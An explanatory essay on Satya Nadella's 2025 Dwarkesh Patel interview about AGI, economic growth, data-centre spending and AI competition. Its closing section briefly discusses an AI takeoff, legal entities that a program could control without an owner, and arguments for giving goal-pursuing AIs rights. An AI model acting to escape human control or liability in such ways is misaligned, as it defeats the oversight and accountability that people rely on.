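# Satya Nadella on AGI, Compute, Quantum Computing and the Limits of Deployment: the Dwarkesh Podcast Interview of February 2025

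## The interview and its claim that economic growth is the test of AGI

On 19 February 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews scientists, historians and technology executives, published a 76-minute conversation with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Microsoft sells Windows and the Office programs, and rents out computing power through its Azure business. It is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). In an October 2025 deal, it took a 27% stake, which Computing valued at about $135 billion in *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*.

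On the day of the interview, Microsoft announced Majorana 1 and Muse, both tied to papers in *Nature*. Majorana 1 is a chip meant as the basis of a quantum computer. Muse is a model trained on recorded gameplay that generates game footage in response to a player's controller.

Much of the conversation was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the cognitive work people can do. In the published transcript, *Satya Nadella*, Patel used a similar definition when he asked whether one system would automate "anything anybody can do on a computer". Companies and researchers use other definitions, some much easier to meet. Nadella objected to announcing that a system has met any such definition, and proposed economic growth as the test.

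### The argument from the Industrial Revolution

Patel raised the subject by citing Microsoft's AI revenue, which the company had recently reported as $13 billion a year. He estimated that at its current growth rate, this would reach $130 billion in about four years, and he asked what Microsoft would do with so much machine intelligence. Instead of starting with Microsoft, Nadella said that if intelligence is about to become abundant, the first thing to look at is GDP, the total output of an economy.

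Nadella started from the AI industry's comparison of its technology to the Industrial Revolution. An industrial revolution raises productivity across the economy, so anyone who accepts the comparison should expect output to grow faster. He argued that the main gains should go to the businesses that use AI, because intelligence itself will be a plentiful commodity, and that the sales of AI companies are therefore a poor guide to AI's value. He also rejected the idea that those companies can settle the question by declaring that they have reached AGI, since they would be choosing the test and grading their own results. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said. Benchmark hacking means tuning a system to a particular test so that its score rises without any improvement in the underlying ability. His own benchmark was "the world growing at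 10%".

Economic growth is an attractive test because government statisticians compile GDP, and no AI company can train a model to score well on it. But growth tests AI's effect on the economy, while the claim that a system can do any office job is about ability, and one can check it by giving the system office jobs. Growth is a test of AGI only if we assume that firms would put such a system to work quickly and that the results would show up in measured output.

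### What 10% would mean

Nadella was imprecise with his figures, naming 10%, 7% and, for the developed world after inflation, 5%. He also guessed that rich countries were growing at 2%, or zero after inflation. That is a mistake, since the familiar 2% is already adjusted for inflation. Rich countries would therefore have to grow two and a half times as fast to reach his 5%, and the world, which grows at about 3%, would have to grow more than three times as fast to reach 10%.

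| Yearly growth | Added in the first year to a $100 trillion economy | Years to double | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3 trillion | 23.4 | 1.8 times |
| 5% | $5 trillion | 14.2 | 2.7 times |
| 7% | $7 trillion | 10.2 | 3.9 times |
| 10% | $10 trillion | 7.3 | 6.7 times |

In the interview, Patel calculated that 10% growth in a $100 trillion economy would add $10 trillion a year, and asked why Microsoft was then spending $80 billion on capacity and not $800 billion. At 3% growth, the economy would add $3 trillion in the first year anyway, so AI's part is nearer $7 trillion. After six years, however, an economy growing at 10% would produce about $58 trillion a year more than one growing at 3%.

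Later in the conversation Patel compared gains of this order with the world's total wages, which he put at around $60 trillion. To get them, he said, "you kind of have to automate labor" or supplement it very heavily. The arithmetic supports him, since an economy that grew 10% a year for several years would add output equal to the whole present wage bill, and it is hard to see how that much extra work could be done without machines. Nadella offered growth as a replacement for talk about AGI, but a world that passed his test would probably have something close to AGI.

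By October 2026 no such growth had appeared in the statistics. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was forecasting real global growth of 3.1% for 2026 (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026), down from 3.5% in 2025 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Advanced economies were on course to grow 2.1% in 2026, and the IMF expected their growth to slow to 1.9% in 2027.

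AI contributes to these numbers. Lawder reported that strong AI investment was offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, which had kept oil above $100 a barrel. That investment is real output, and a new data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not its machines are later put to good use. But Nadella wanted to see the firms that use AI become more productive. "It can't just be supply-side," he said in February 2025. There is some sign of this, as ABC News listed rapid AI adoption among the factors keeping growth on track in certain countries, but it has not yet raised the overall figures.

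### Hard cases for the criterion

Taken literally, "Industrial Revolution type of growth" is slower than the growth Nadella was complaining about, so the Industrial Revolution itself would have failed the test. In *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley (1992) estimated that Britain's economy grew by less than 2% a year between 1780 and 1831, and population growth accounts for most of that. Cotton and iron changed quickly, but they made up a small part of the economy, and most people went on working in the old ways for decades. The period stood out because growth continued and compounded.

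Economies can also grow fast without AGI. China grew at close to 10% a year for three decades after 1978 by moving farm workers into factories, investing heavily and adopting technology that already existed abroad. India was growing at about 7% in 2026, and the IMF expected growth in the Middle East and Central Asia to reach 6.3% in 2027, largely because the region was recovering from a contraction the year before (both figures from ABC News). This objection only partly applies to Nadella, because he was speaking of the world and of the developed world, and rich countries have no richer ones to copy. Of his three numbers, 5% growth in the developed world would probably be the best evidence of AGI, provided that it lasted for years and didn't follow a war or a slump.

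A capable AI might also go unnoticed in the growth figures for a long time. Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, described how American factories took about four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to rebuild their plants around the electric motor. Nadella expects a similar delay. Asked how fast companies would deploy working agents, he said the difficulty was changing how people work. He recalled that multinationals once made forecasts by fax and interoffice memo, until somebody emailed a spreadsheet around and the entire process changed. If he is right, growth would trail AGI by years, and 3% growth would be weak evidence about what the systems can do. AI systems became far more capable between February 2025 and the end of 2026, while world growth fell. An oil shock accounts for some of the fall, which shows another weakness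 of the measure, since GDP also responds to events other than AI progress, such as wars.

Some benefits never enter GDP. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up search engines for a year. The median answer was $17,530, although search engines are free to use. These answers can't be compared with sales figures, and people may well exaggerate. Still, Nadella's own hopes for AI include very cheap medical help in poor countries, and replacing a paid diagnosis with a free one can lower measured output while leaving the patient better off.

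### What economists expect

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred, in large part because they have different kinds of AI in mind.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI that can substitute for human labour across the board could raise economic growth about tenfold, to some 30% a year. Their central argument is that people in an ordinary economy can invest output in more machines but not in more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If AI can do the workers' jobs, investment buys labour as well, and doubling all the inputs doubles output. Some of the new "workers" also do research, so technology improves faster and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and physical bottlenecks in production, and judged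 explosive growth plausible but warned against high confidence in it.

The research group Epoch AI built a related mechanism into a simulation called GATE in 2025. In the model, spending on computing lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and part of that output goes back into computing. World economic growth can pass 10% well before AI automates every task. The result depends heavily on how much computing full automation needs, which nobody knows.

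Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), explained why partial automation may produce much less growth. If tasks complement one another, the slow ones limit total output. Suppose output is the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each task, a standard way to represent tasks that substitute poorly for one another. If machines do half of the tasks in unlimited quantity and people go on doing the other half as before, output only doubles. If the workers whose tasks were automated all move to the remaining ones, it quadruples. A decade of growth at 10% instead of 3% makes an economy about 1.9 times as large as it would otherwise have been, so the doubling would sustain Nadella's rate for roughly ten years. Growth would then fall back until machines could do more of the remaining tasks.

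The lowest well-known estimate is Daron Acemoglu's, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. An average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks would raise productivity by 0.66% over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. The method is transparent, and its result depends heavily on the share of tasks. Acemoglu drew that share from studies of early language models, and it looks low for systems that can carry out long pieces of work alone.

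Acemoglu estimated the effect of a tool that makes some tasks cheaper, while Erdil and Besiroglu asked what would happen if labour stopped being scarce, so their estimates contradict each other less than they seem to. Nadella's 10% is far above any estimate based on assumptions like Acemoglu's. Expecting it requires believing that AI will take over most work and that the tasks left to people won't slow the rest.

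### Whether cognitive work can run out

Near the end of the interview, Patel said he still could not tell whether Nadella thought "AGI is a thing". Nadella answered that the usual definition assumes a fixed stock of cognitive labour, and that no such stock exists. An AI agent may take over sorting his email, but he then has the new job of reviewing the three drafts it selects for his attention. If he has many agents, somebody has to manage them, and that is cognitive labour too. He warned against confusing the knowledge worker with the knowledge work of the day.

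Patel asked, "But will AI ever get to the second thing?" Nadella replied that it may, but that there will then be a third thing. Patel pointed out that horses can still go where cars cannot, yet nobody employs them by the million any more. Nadella answered that people have valued this narrow band of "cognitive labor" for only about 200 years, and asked why powerful cognitive machines could not exist alongside people who keep their own agency.

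Economic research gives some support to the first part of this. *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, models an economy in which automation removes tasks from workers while new tasks keep appearing, and workers keep their share of income if the new tasks arrive fast enough. But the model assumes that people start out better than machines at each new task. That was true with spreadsheets and power looms, which could do one kind of thing and left everything else to their users, but AGI would change it. A system that can do nearly all cognitive work can review the three drafts as soon as that job exists. Nadella's sequence of second and third things gives people steady work only while AI needs time to catch up at each step, and he offered no reason why it always would.

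The horse comparison has a weak point too, because people, unlike horses, can own property and vote, and can use both to secure an income or keep certain jobs for themselves. People may also prefer a human teacher or nurse, however capable machines become. Nadella came close to this argument in his reply about agency. He didn't mention wages there, although elsewhere in the interview he insisted that democracies need a return on labour.

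His argument about definitions was stronger. If cognitive work keeps changing, "all cognitive labor" means little without a date. An AI that could do every office task of 2025 would meet one reasonable definition of AGI, but people might still have plenty of work to do in 2035.

### The yardsticks in OpenAI's charter and contract

The best-known definition of AGI has the same difficulty. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Work loses much of its price when machines do it cheaply, so the set of valuable tasks changes as automation proceeds. The definition at least concerns ability, which one could in principle test job by job without waiting for national accounts.

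For several years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2019 OpenAI referred only to licensing "pre-AGI technologies". In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

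The profit definition is almost the reverse of Nadella's. It is based on the seller's earnings, and he thought sellers would receive the smaller part of the gains. OpenAI could have met it without visibly changing world growth, since $100 billion is a thousandth of a $100 trillion economy. A company might also earn such profits from a popular product that falls far short of doing most human work.

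Nadella had a commercial reason to belittle declarations of AGI when he made his remark about "self-claiming". The clause was still in force, and Microsoft would have lost valuable rights if OpenAI had successfully declared AGI. His argument still has to be judged on its merits, and the demand for a test that the claimant does not control is sound.

The contract no longer seems to need a definition of AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 that its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The day before the announcement, Altman (2026) restated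 OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone in *Our principles*, this time without defining the term.

### How the press and forums read it

Most of the coverage led with the phrase "nonsensical benchmark hacking", as in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* and Windows Central's *Microsoft boss Satya Nadella dismisses AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*. TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella goes on Dwarkesh Patel dismisses AGI hype* (2025), dated 20 February, gave equal weight to the growth figure, which it called Nadella's only meaningful benchmark.

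Futurism went further, claiming in its headline that Nadella had admitted AI generates almost no value. The article quotes him correctly, but the transcript contains no such admission. The closest he came was to say that rich countries are barely growing, which suggests that AI had not yet changed the economy as a whole. He did not say that customers got nothing from it, and in the same answers he pointed to Microsoft's inference revenue, which is what customers pay to run models, as his check on whether demand was real.

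The Effective Altruism Forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* quotes the February interview at length and argues that, behind his friendly manner, Nadella "doesn't buy the idea that there will be AGI anytime soon". This claim is narrower than the one in the title, and the February transcript doesn't quite support either. Nadella gave no date for AGI and did not call it impossible. He said that machines could probably automate today's knowledge work, and when Patel pressed him on the next level up, he answered "It may". He objected to the idea that there is a final level. Some of the post's evidence for Nadella's doubts comes from another interview, in which Patel asked about AI laboratories' projections of $100 billion in revenue.

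However, the reading in the post's title had a good source. Patel introduced the episode on his site by promising to explain why Nadella "doesn't believe in AGI but does believe in 10% economic growth". The second half is doubtful as well, since Nadella had proposed 10% as a standard for other people's claims and never argued that it was coming. He came closest to predicting it in a joke, when Patel remarked that a few more chief executives like the last ones would make Microsoft as big as the world economy, and Nadella replied that the world would be growing at 10%, "so we'll be fine".

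## How much computing capacity to build, and who profits from it

Patel took the 10% benchmark as a reason for Microsoft to spend far more. He suggested that if the world economy might grow that fast within a couple of years, and the bottleneck would be computing power to run the AIs doing the work, then the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on data centres in the year to June 2025 was too little. "Shouldn't you be doing like $800 billion?" he asked. Nadella replied "That is correct", then explained why he wasn't spending that much.

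### Why $80 billion and not $800 billion

Nadella said Microsoft, like other companies that build infrastructure, had taken the risk of building on the assumption that customers would follow. But he said supply and demand have to match eventually, and that a company can "go off the rails completely" if it believes its own hype. He used inference revenue to check demand. Spending and revenue need not match at every moment, he said, but he wanted proof that earlier investment had turned into present demand before he invested again, "maybe exponentially even".

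He put no numbers on this, but they can be roughly estimated. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, a second interview from November 2025, Patel put the life of such equipment at about five years. Microsoft would then have to earn back $16 billion a year on an $80 billion outlay, a little more than the $13 billion a year it was earning from AI at the time of the February interview. An $800 billion outlay would require $160 billion a year, more than even the $130 billion in annual AI revenue that Patel projected in four years' time. (These figures leave out running costs and the fact that buildings outlast chips.) But if AI added about $7 trillion to world output in a first year of 10% growth, $160 billion would be little more than 2% of that. The larger outlay pays off if such growth arrives before the chips wear out, and could ruin the company if it arrives ten years later.

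Patel thought this was too cautious for a man who had backed OpenAI in 2019, before it had a product to bring in revenue. He added that railway builders in the Industrial Revolution hadn't waited for ticket sales either. "There was a lot of money lost," Nadella said. Patel agreed but still thought some chance of multiplying world growth by five or ten should justify spending hundreds of billions. Both precedents are weaker than they look. Microsoft could have written off its first $1 billion in OpenAI without much trouble. And when railway companies failed, their track stayed in the ground and later owners used it for decades, whereas the chips in a 2025 data centre will be out of date by the early 2030s.

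Nadella also cared about what kind of capacity to build. Developers train a large model on a huge cluster of tightly linked chips, but its users are spread around the world. Signals take time to travel, so one data centre in Texas cannot serve them all. Applications also need storage and ordinary processors close by. In the November 2025 interview he added a legal reason: European rules prevent Microsoft from sending some customers' data to Texas and back. His other interviewer that day, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, asked why distance should matter once an AI agent works alone for hours. Nadella agreed that it would matter less, though the data rules would remain.

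By then his budgeting rule was that Microsoft should treat computing for research as R&D and scale it up steadily, perhaps tenfold every two years or so. The rest of its computing capacity should follow demand. A company may build ahead of its customers, he said, "but you better have a demand plan".

### Cheaper intelligence and Jevons' paradox

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it claimed could rival American ones at a fraction of the cost, and investors questioned whether AI would need so many data centres. Nadella responded on social media by citing Jevons' paradox. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power.

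Whether AI follows the same pattern depends on how much more buyers use when the price falls. Suppose a firm uses 100 million tokens a month (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) at $10 per million, so it spends $1,000. If the price falls to $1 per million, its spending rises only if it uses more than ten times as many tokens. Using five times as many would halve its bill, and using twenty times as many would double it.

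The reason the price fell also matters to a company that owns data centres. If better software lets each chip produce ten times as many tokens, the cost of producing a token falls along with its price, and the company needs more chips only if token use grows more than tenfold. If the price fell because everyone overbuilt, the cost of producing a token stays the same and somebody loses money.

Nadella's evidence came from cloud computing. Companies once bought servers and software licences outright, and they used far more computing when they could rent it by the hour. He recalled that Microsoft had sold a little database software in India, but its cloud business there became much bigger than its server business had ever been.

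Patel doubted that price was holding AI back. He put the price of tokens at about two cents per million and said he would happily pay a hundred times as much for a smarter model. Nadella answered that AI has to get better and cheaper, and that cheap tokens matter most in settings like poor countries' health systems.

Later figures partly support each of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised its quarterly revenue from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so heavier use far outweighed the lower prices. Jevons' paradox predicts this, but the models were also improving, and the totals can't separate the effect of lower prices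 from that of better models. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that token prices for high-quality models had come in above expectations, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). That fits Patel's view that customers will pay for quality.

### Why Nadella expected no single winner

When Patel asked where the value in AI would end up, Nadella named the hyperscalers first. He cited a rule of thumb from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing. If that is right, each equal step up in ability requires multiplying computing by the same factor, say ten, and the companies that supply computing do well. Nadella did not draw this conclusion, but the rule also makes it expensive for any developer to pull far ahead, since one that spends ten times as much as a rival gains only one step.

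Nadella was less sure who would profit from the models themselves, but he did not expect a winner-take-all market. He had learned from competing against Oracle and IBM that corporate buyers insist on more than one supplier, so he had not accepted investors' claims that Amazon had already won cloud computing. He expected open-source models to limit the dominance of closed ones, much as open-source operating systems had limited that of Windows. If AI turned out to be as powerful as people said, governments would not let private companies run everything. Since a model needs storage and ordinary processors as well as AI chips, its developer would always depend on some hyperscaler's machines. He made an exception for consumer products, where ChatGPT already had a lead that rivals might never close.

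Patel objected that people had once dismissed the cloud as a commodity too, "just a chip and a box", yet hyperscalers earn excellent margins. He added that a company with AGI could use it to develop better AI, which would entrench its lead. Nadella answered the first point by saying that nothing is a commodity at scale, and that he had only meant there would be several winners. He said little about the second beyond repeating that models run on hyperscale computing. The leader would therefore have to pay a company like Microsoft, but it could still keep its lead.

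In November 2025 Patel put the objection more strongly. He expected models eventually to learn on the job, as people do. Copies of one model could then work throughout the economy, each learning a different job, and pool what they learned. The leading model would know how to do everything, and its rivals would be unable to catch up. Nadella conceded that if one model saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop". But he said the market was moving the other way, with customers using several models just as they use several kinds of database, and he doubted that one model could gain such an advantage in every industry and country at once.

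Dylan Patel's figures for AI coding tools partly supported Nadella. At the end of 2024, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had nearly the whole market, worth about $500 million a year. A year later the market was worth $5 billion to $6 billion and Copilot had less than a quarter of it, so its early lead did not last. But Patel also pointed out that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from well below 40% to over 60% during 2025, even as open-source competitors multiplied, so several developers can share a market and still charge well above their costs.

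None of this fully answers Dwarkesh Patel's point, because he was asking about models that keep learning after release. Unlike a database, such a model could get better at one customer's work by handling another's. A better defence would be that companies can refuse to let a supplier train on their data, though they might not refuse if accepting gave them a much better AI worker.

### Leases, shortages and prices

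Nadella's one testable forecast was that "there will be overbuild" because companies and countries would race to add computing capacity, and that prices would come down. Microsoft both builds and leases data centres, and he was "thrilled" that it would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Two days after the interview, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of American data centres and let agreements for more than a gigawatt at larger sites expire (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). (The industry measures capacity by the electricity it draws, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The analysts first guessed that Microsoft had too much capacity, but by the following Monday they attributed the pullback to OpenAI turning to other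 suppliers, such as Oracle. Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas but would still spend over $80 billion that year. TechRadar's *Is Microsoft hesitating on AI?* contrasted the cancellations with Nadella's remark about leasing. The two are compatible, because a company that expects leases to be cheaper in 2027 has good reason to drop some of its expensive ones in 2025.

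Microsoft continued to pull back in the spring. In March, TD Cowen raised its estimate of the canceled data center capacity to as much as two gigawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen*. In April, Microsoft said it was "slowing or pausing" some construction, including a $1 billion project in Ohio (O'Brien (2025), in *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*). But Google took over capacity that Microsoft had given up abroad, and Meta did the same in the United States, according to TD Cowen's supply-chain checks, described in Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*.

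By November 2025 Microsoft had what Nadella called "real capacity constraints" and was renting capacity from Oracle and from smaller specialists such as Nebius and Lambda. Dylan Patel estimated that the pause had cut Microsoft's likely capacity in 2028 from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about nine and a half. Nadella defended the pause, saying he hadn't wanted Microsoft to become a landlord for one big customer, OpenAI, or to fill its buildings with a single generation of chips when Nvidia was bringing out new ones so quickly.

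Microsoft now spends about twice the $80 billion a year that Patel had thought too little. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reported that its capital expenditure was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026 and that Hood expected about $170 billion for the calendar year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together were on course to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, approaching the sum that Patel had suggested for Microsoft alone. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for the September quarter, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026), but outside suppliers delivered late. Hood told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply," and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results showed $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue still to come.

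In hindsight, Microsoft would probably have done better to keep at least some of the sites it gave up. But this does not come close to showing that it should have spent $800 billion, more than twice its yearly revenue even at the 2026 rate.

Prices have not yet fallen as Nadella expected. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed computing bought on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. In a glut, short-term capacity would be cheap. Computing took 58% of Anthropic's revenue, or nearly $10 billion in three months (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Memory and storage had also become more expensive, according to a report on Microsoft's October earnings call (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*).

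But the forecast was for 2027 and 2028, and it could still come true. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 times its latest quarterly revenue, annualized. At least $44.9 billion of this will go to Microsoft by May 2033, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. If AI revenue disappointed, a lot of computing capacity could come onto the market at once. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, saw slowing growth as one reason for the collapse in the shares of CoreWeave and similar firms, which had borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build data centres. Nadella would get his cheap leases in such a slump, but Microsoft would also be relying on payments from struggling customers.

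### Open-weight models as a check

Nadella's forecast about competition has been more accurate. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have spread among American companies, and many of these models are Chinese. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, named Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor, among the companies using them. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the developers anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

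These details come from an investigation by two US House committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They concluded that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. That is close to the mechanism Nadella described, because a closed developer can't charge much for work that a free model does nearly as well. This limit on prices seems to apply mostly to routine work, though, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when these free models were available.

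Microsoft has behaved like the corporate buyers Nadella described. Its Copilot assistant for Office once ran only on OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2025 an executive, Charles Lamanna, proposed paying Anthropic for better ones, an idea he later called "heresy" at the time. Copilot now divides tasks among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Parekh (2026), in *AI*).

Nadella expected both open-source models and governments to prevent a single winner, but these two safeguards may work against each other. The House committees regard the Chinese open-source models as a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years and cost billions. If the US government restricted those models before American developers offered comparable ones, the developers of closed models would face less competition.

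### Nadella's warnings in 2026

By June 2026, Nadella was presenting concentration in AI as a danger. In an essay that month, he warned of companies in every sector losing value to "a few models that eat everything they see", and said there was "no societal permission" for AI that hollows out whole industries. Moore (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'* that he compared the moment to the early years of globalisation. Nadella proposed that each firm build its own systems that learn from its staff and do not depend on any one AI model. Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, called this convenient, because firms would need a company like Microsoft to help them do it. Microsoft had launched its own business models the week before and promoted them as "hill climbing machines", a phrase also used in the essay.

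He went further in November 2026, at a roundtable with reporters after his keynote at Microsoft's Ignite conference. Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for someone convinced that AGI will change everything, although he limited this to its effect on the economy and politics. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reproduces much of The Verge's account. He said "the model has no limits" and could become a healthcare company or a bank, or take over the government. He asked what a firm is for if a model learns whatever it sees and absorbs the skills of the firm's employees. If only one firm were left, he said, "it's over", and everyone would be "some affiliate of Anthropic".

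Patel had described this scenario to Nadella a year earlier. Nadella thought it unlikely in 2025, but by late 2026 he was treating it as a serious threat. He still relied on politics to prevent it, arguing that no one in a democracy could win an election if the economy had only capital and no labour. The timing of his warning also suited Microsoft, because the danger he described threatened Office as well. Another reporter had just asked him about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's.

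In December, Nadella (2026) turned to costs in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*. He distinguished building intelligence from building with it, and said that pursuing only the first would be like building a "railroad to nowhere". He borrowed from the economist George Stigler, who showed in 1961 that a buyer should keep searching for information only while another search is likely to gain more than it costs. Nadella wanted firms to buy intelligence the same way, by asking how much of it is worth buying for each task.

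Suppose that a small model handles an insurance claim for one cent and gets 97% right, while a frontier model charges 20 cents and gets 99% right. If a mistake costs $5 to fix, the frontier model saves an average of 10 cents a claim on fixing mistakes but costs 19 cents more to use, so the firm should use the small one. If a mistake costs $50, the frontier model saves a dollar a claim and is worth the extra 19 cents. Nadella gave the example of Unilever, which built, with Microsoft's help, a system for processing trade claims. It began with a frontier model, used it to collect data and set a benchmark, and then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well at a fraction of the cost.

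Nadella now thought that models were "already plenty capable" for much everyday office work. Patel had said in February 2025 that he needed smarter models, not cheaper ones, and Nadella was saying the opposite about this kind of work. Microsoft could still profit if customers bought less intelligence from it, because it also sells the software that chooses between models and rents out machines for running open ones. It also increasingly charges by use, and the number of Copilot customers consuming credits under usage-based billing rose by more than 75% in the September quarter (Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). If lower costs lead customers to automate many more tasks, as Jevons' paradox would suggest, Microsoft benefits.

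The advice is also a partial defence against the single dominant model he had warned of three weeks earlier. A company that tunes its own model on its own records, as Unilever did, doesn't have to hand its expertise to a supplier whose model might learn the whole trade. But this works only while the smaller model does the job about as well as a general one. If a general model had learned claims processing from thousands of other firms and did it much better, Unilever would have good reason to switch back.

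## Legal and social limits on deploying AI

Nadella thought legal and social limits, as well as weak demand, could hold AI back. Patel reminded him that in his 2017 book, *Hit Refresh*, he had written of "birthing a new species" whose intelligence might have no upper limit, and asked whether he expected superhuman AI while he was chief executive. Nadella gave no date, but said people would first have to trust such systems, and that "the one biggest rate limiter" would be how the law adapts to them.

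### The argument from liability

Nadella started from the fact that humans own property, have rights and are liable for harm, while an AI is a tool with no legal standing. If it signs a contract or moves money, it acts on "delegated authority from some human". So nobody can deploy a powerful AI unless a human agrees to answer for the damage, because "no society is going to allow for some human to say, 'AI did that.'" Presumably nobody would agree to answer for a system they cannot control, though Nadella did not say this. He accepted that an AI takeoff, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability, "may be a real problem", but said it would be a problem for the courts first.

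The starting point needs correcting, because companies can also own property and be sued. A company will usually be legally responsible for an AI, and it can pay only a limited amount because its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested.

Many legal scholars share Nadella's view of delegated authority. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, compares AI programs to agents who act for somebody else but have no intentions. Because courts cannot judge such a program by what it meant to do, Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies behind it to objective standards, such as reasonable care. *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, opposes making AI systems legal persons, partly because their makers could then shift liability to a machine with no money.

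Shawn Bayern (2015) argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that American law may already permit something close to an AI without an owner. Someone could set up a limited liability company, adopt an agreement binding the company to follow a program's decisions, and resign as its only member. The program would in effect control a legal entity that can own property and make contracts. Matthew Scherer (2019), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputed this reading of the statutes.

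Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) disagree with Nadella more deeply. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose letting advanced AIs own property, make contracts and sue for injuries. They argue that an AI with no rights has little to lose from a conflict with people, and that trading with them would give it a reason to keep the peace. The argument applies only to AIs that pursue their own goals, which are the kind that people worried about a takeoff have in mind.

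### Whether one permissive country is enough

Patel objected that one of the world's many societies might have a more amenable legal system, and that a takeoff "doesn't have to happen in America". Nadella agreed there would be rogue states and cyber criminals, but said the rest of the world would care about them and does not tolerate them. He was glad there is "a world order" in which rogue actors face consequences.

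That world order has a mixed record. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times since 2006, mostly while under United Nations sanctions. Two days after the interview appeared, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Punishing a state afterwards would do little against a takeoff, which might be irreversible.

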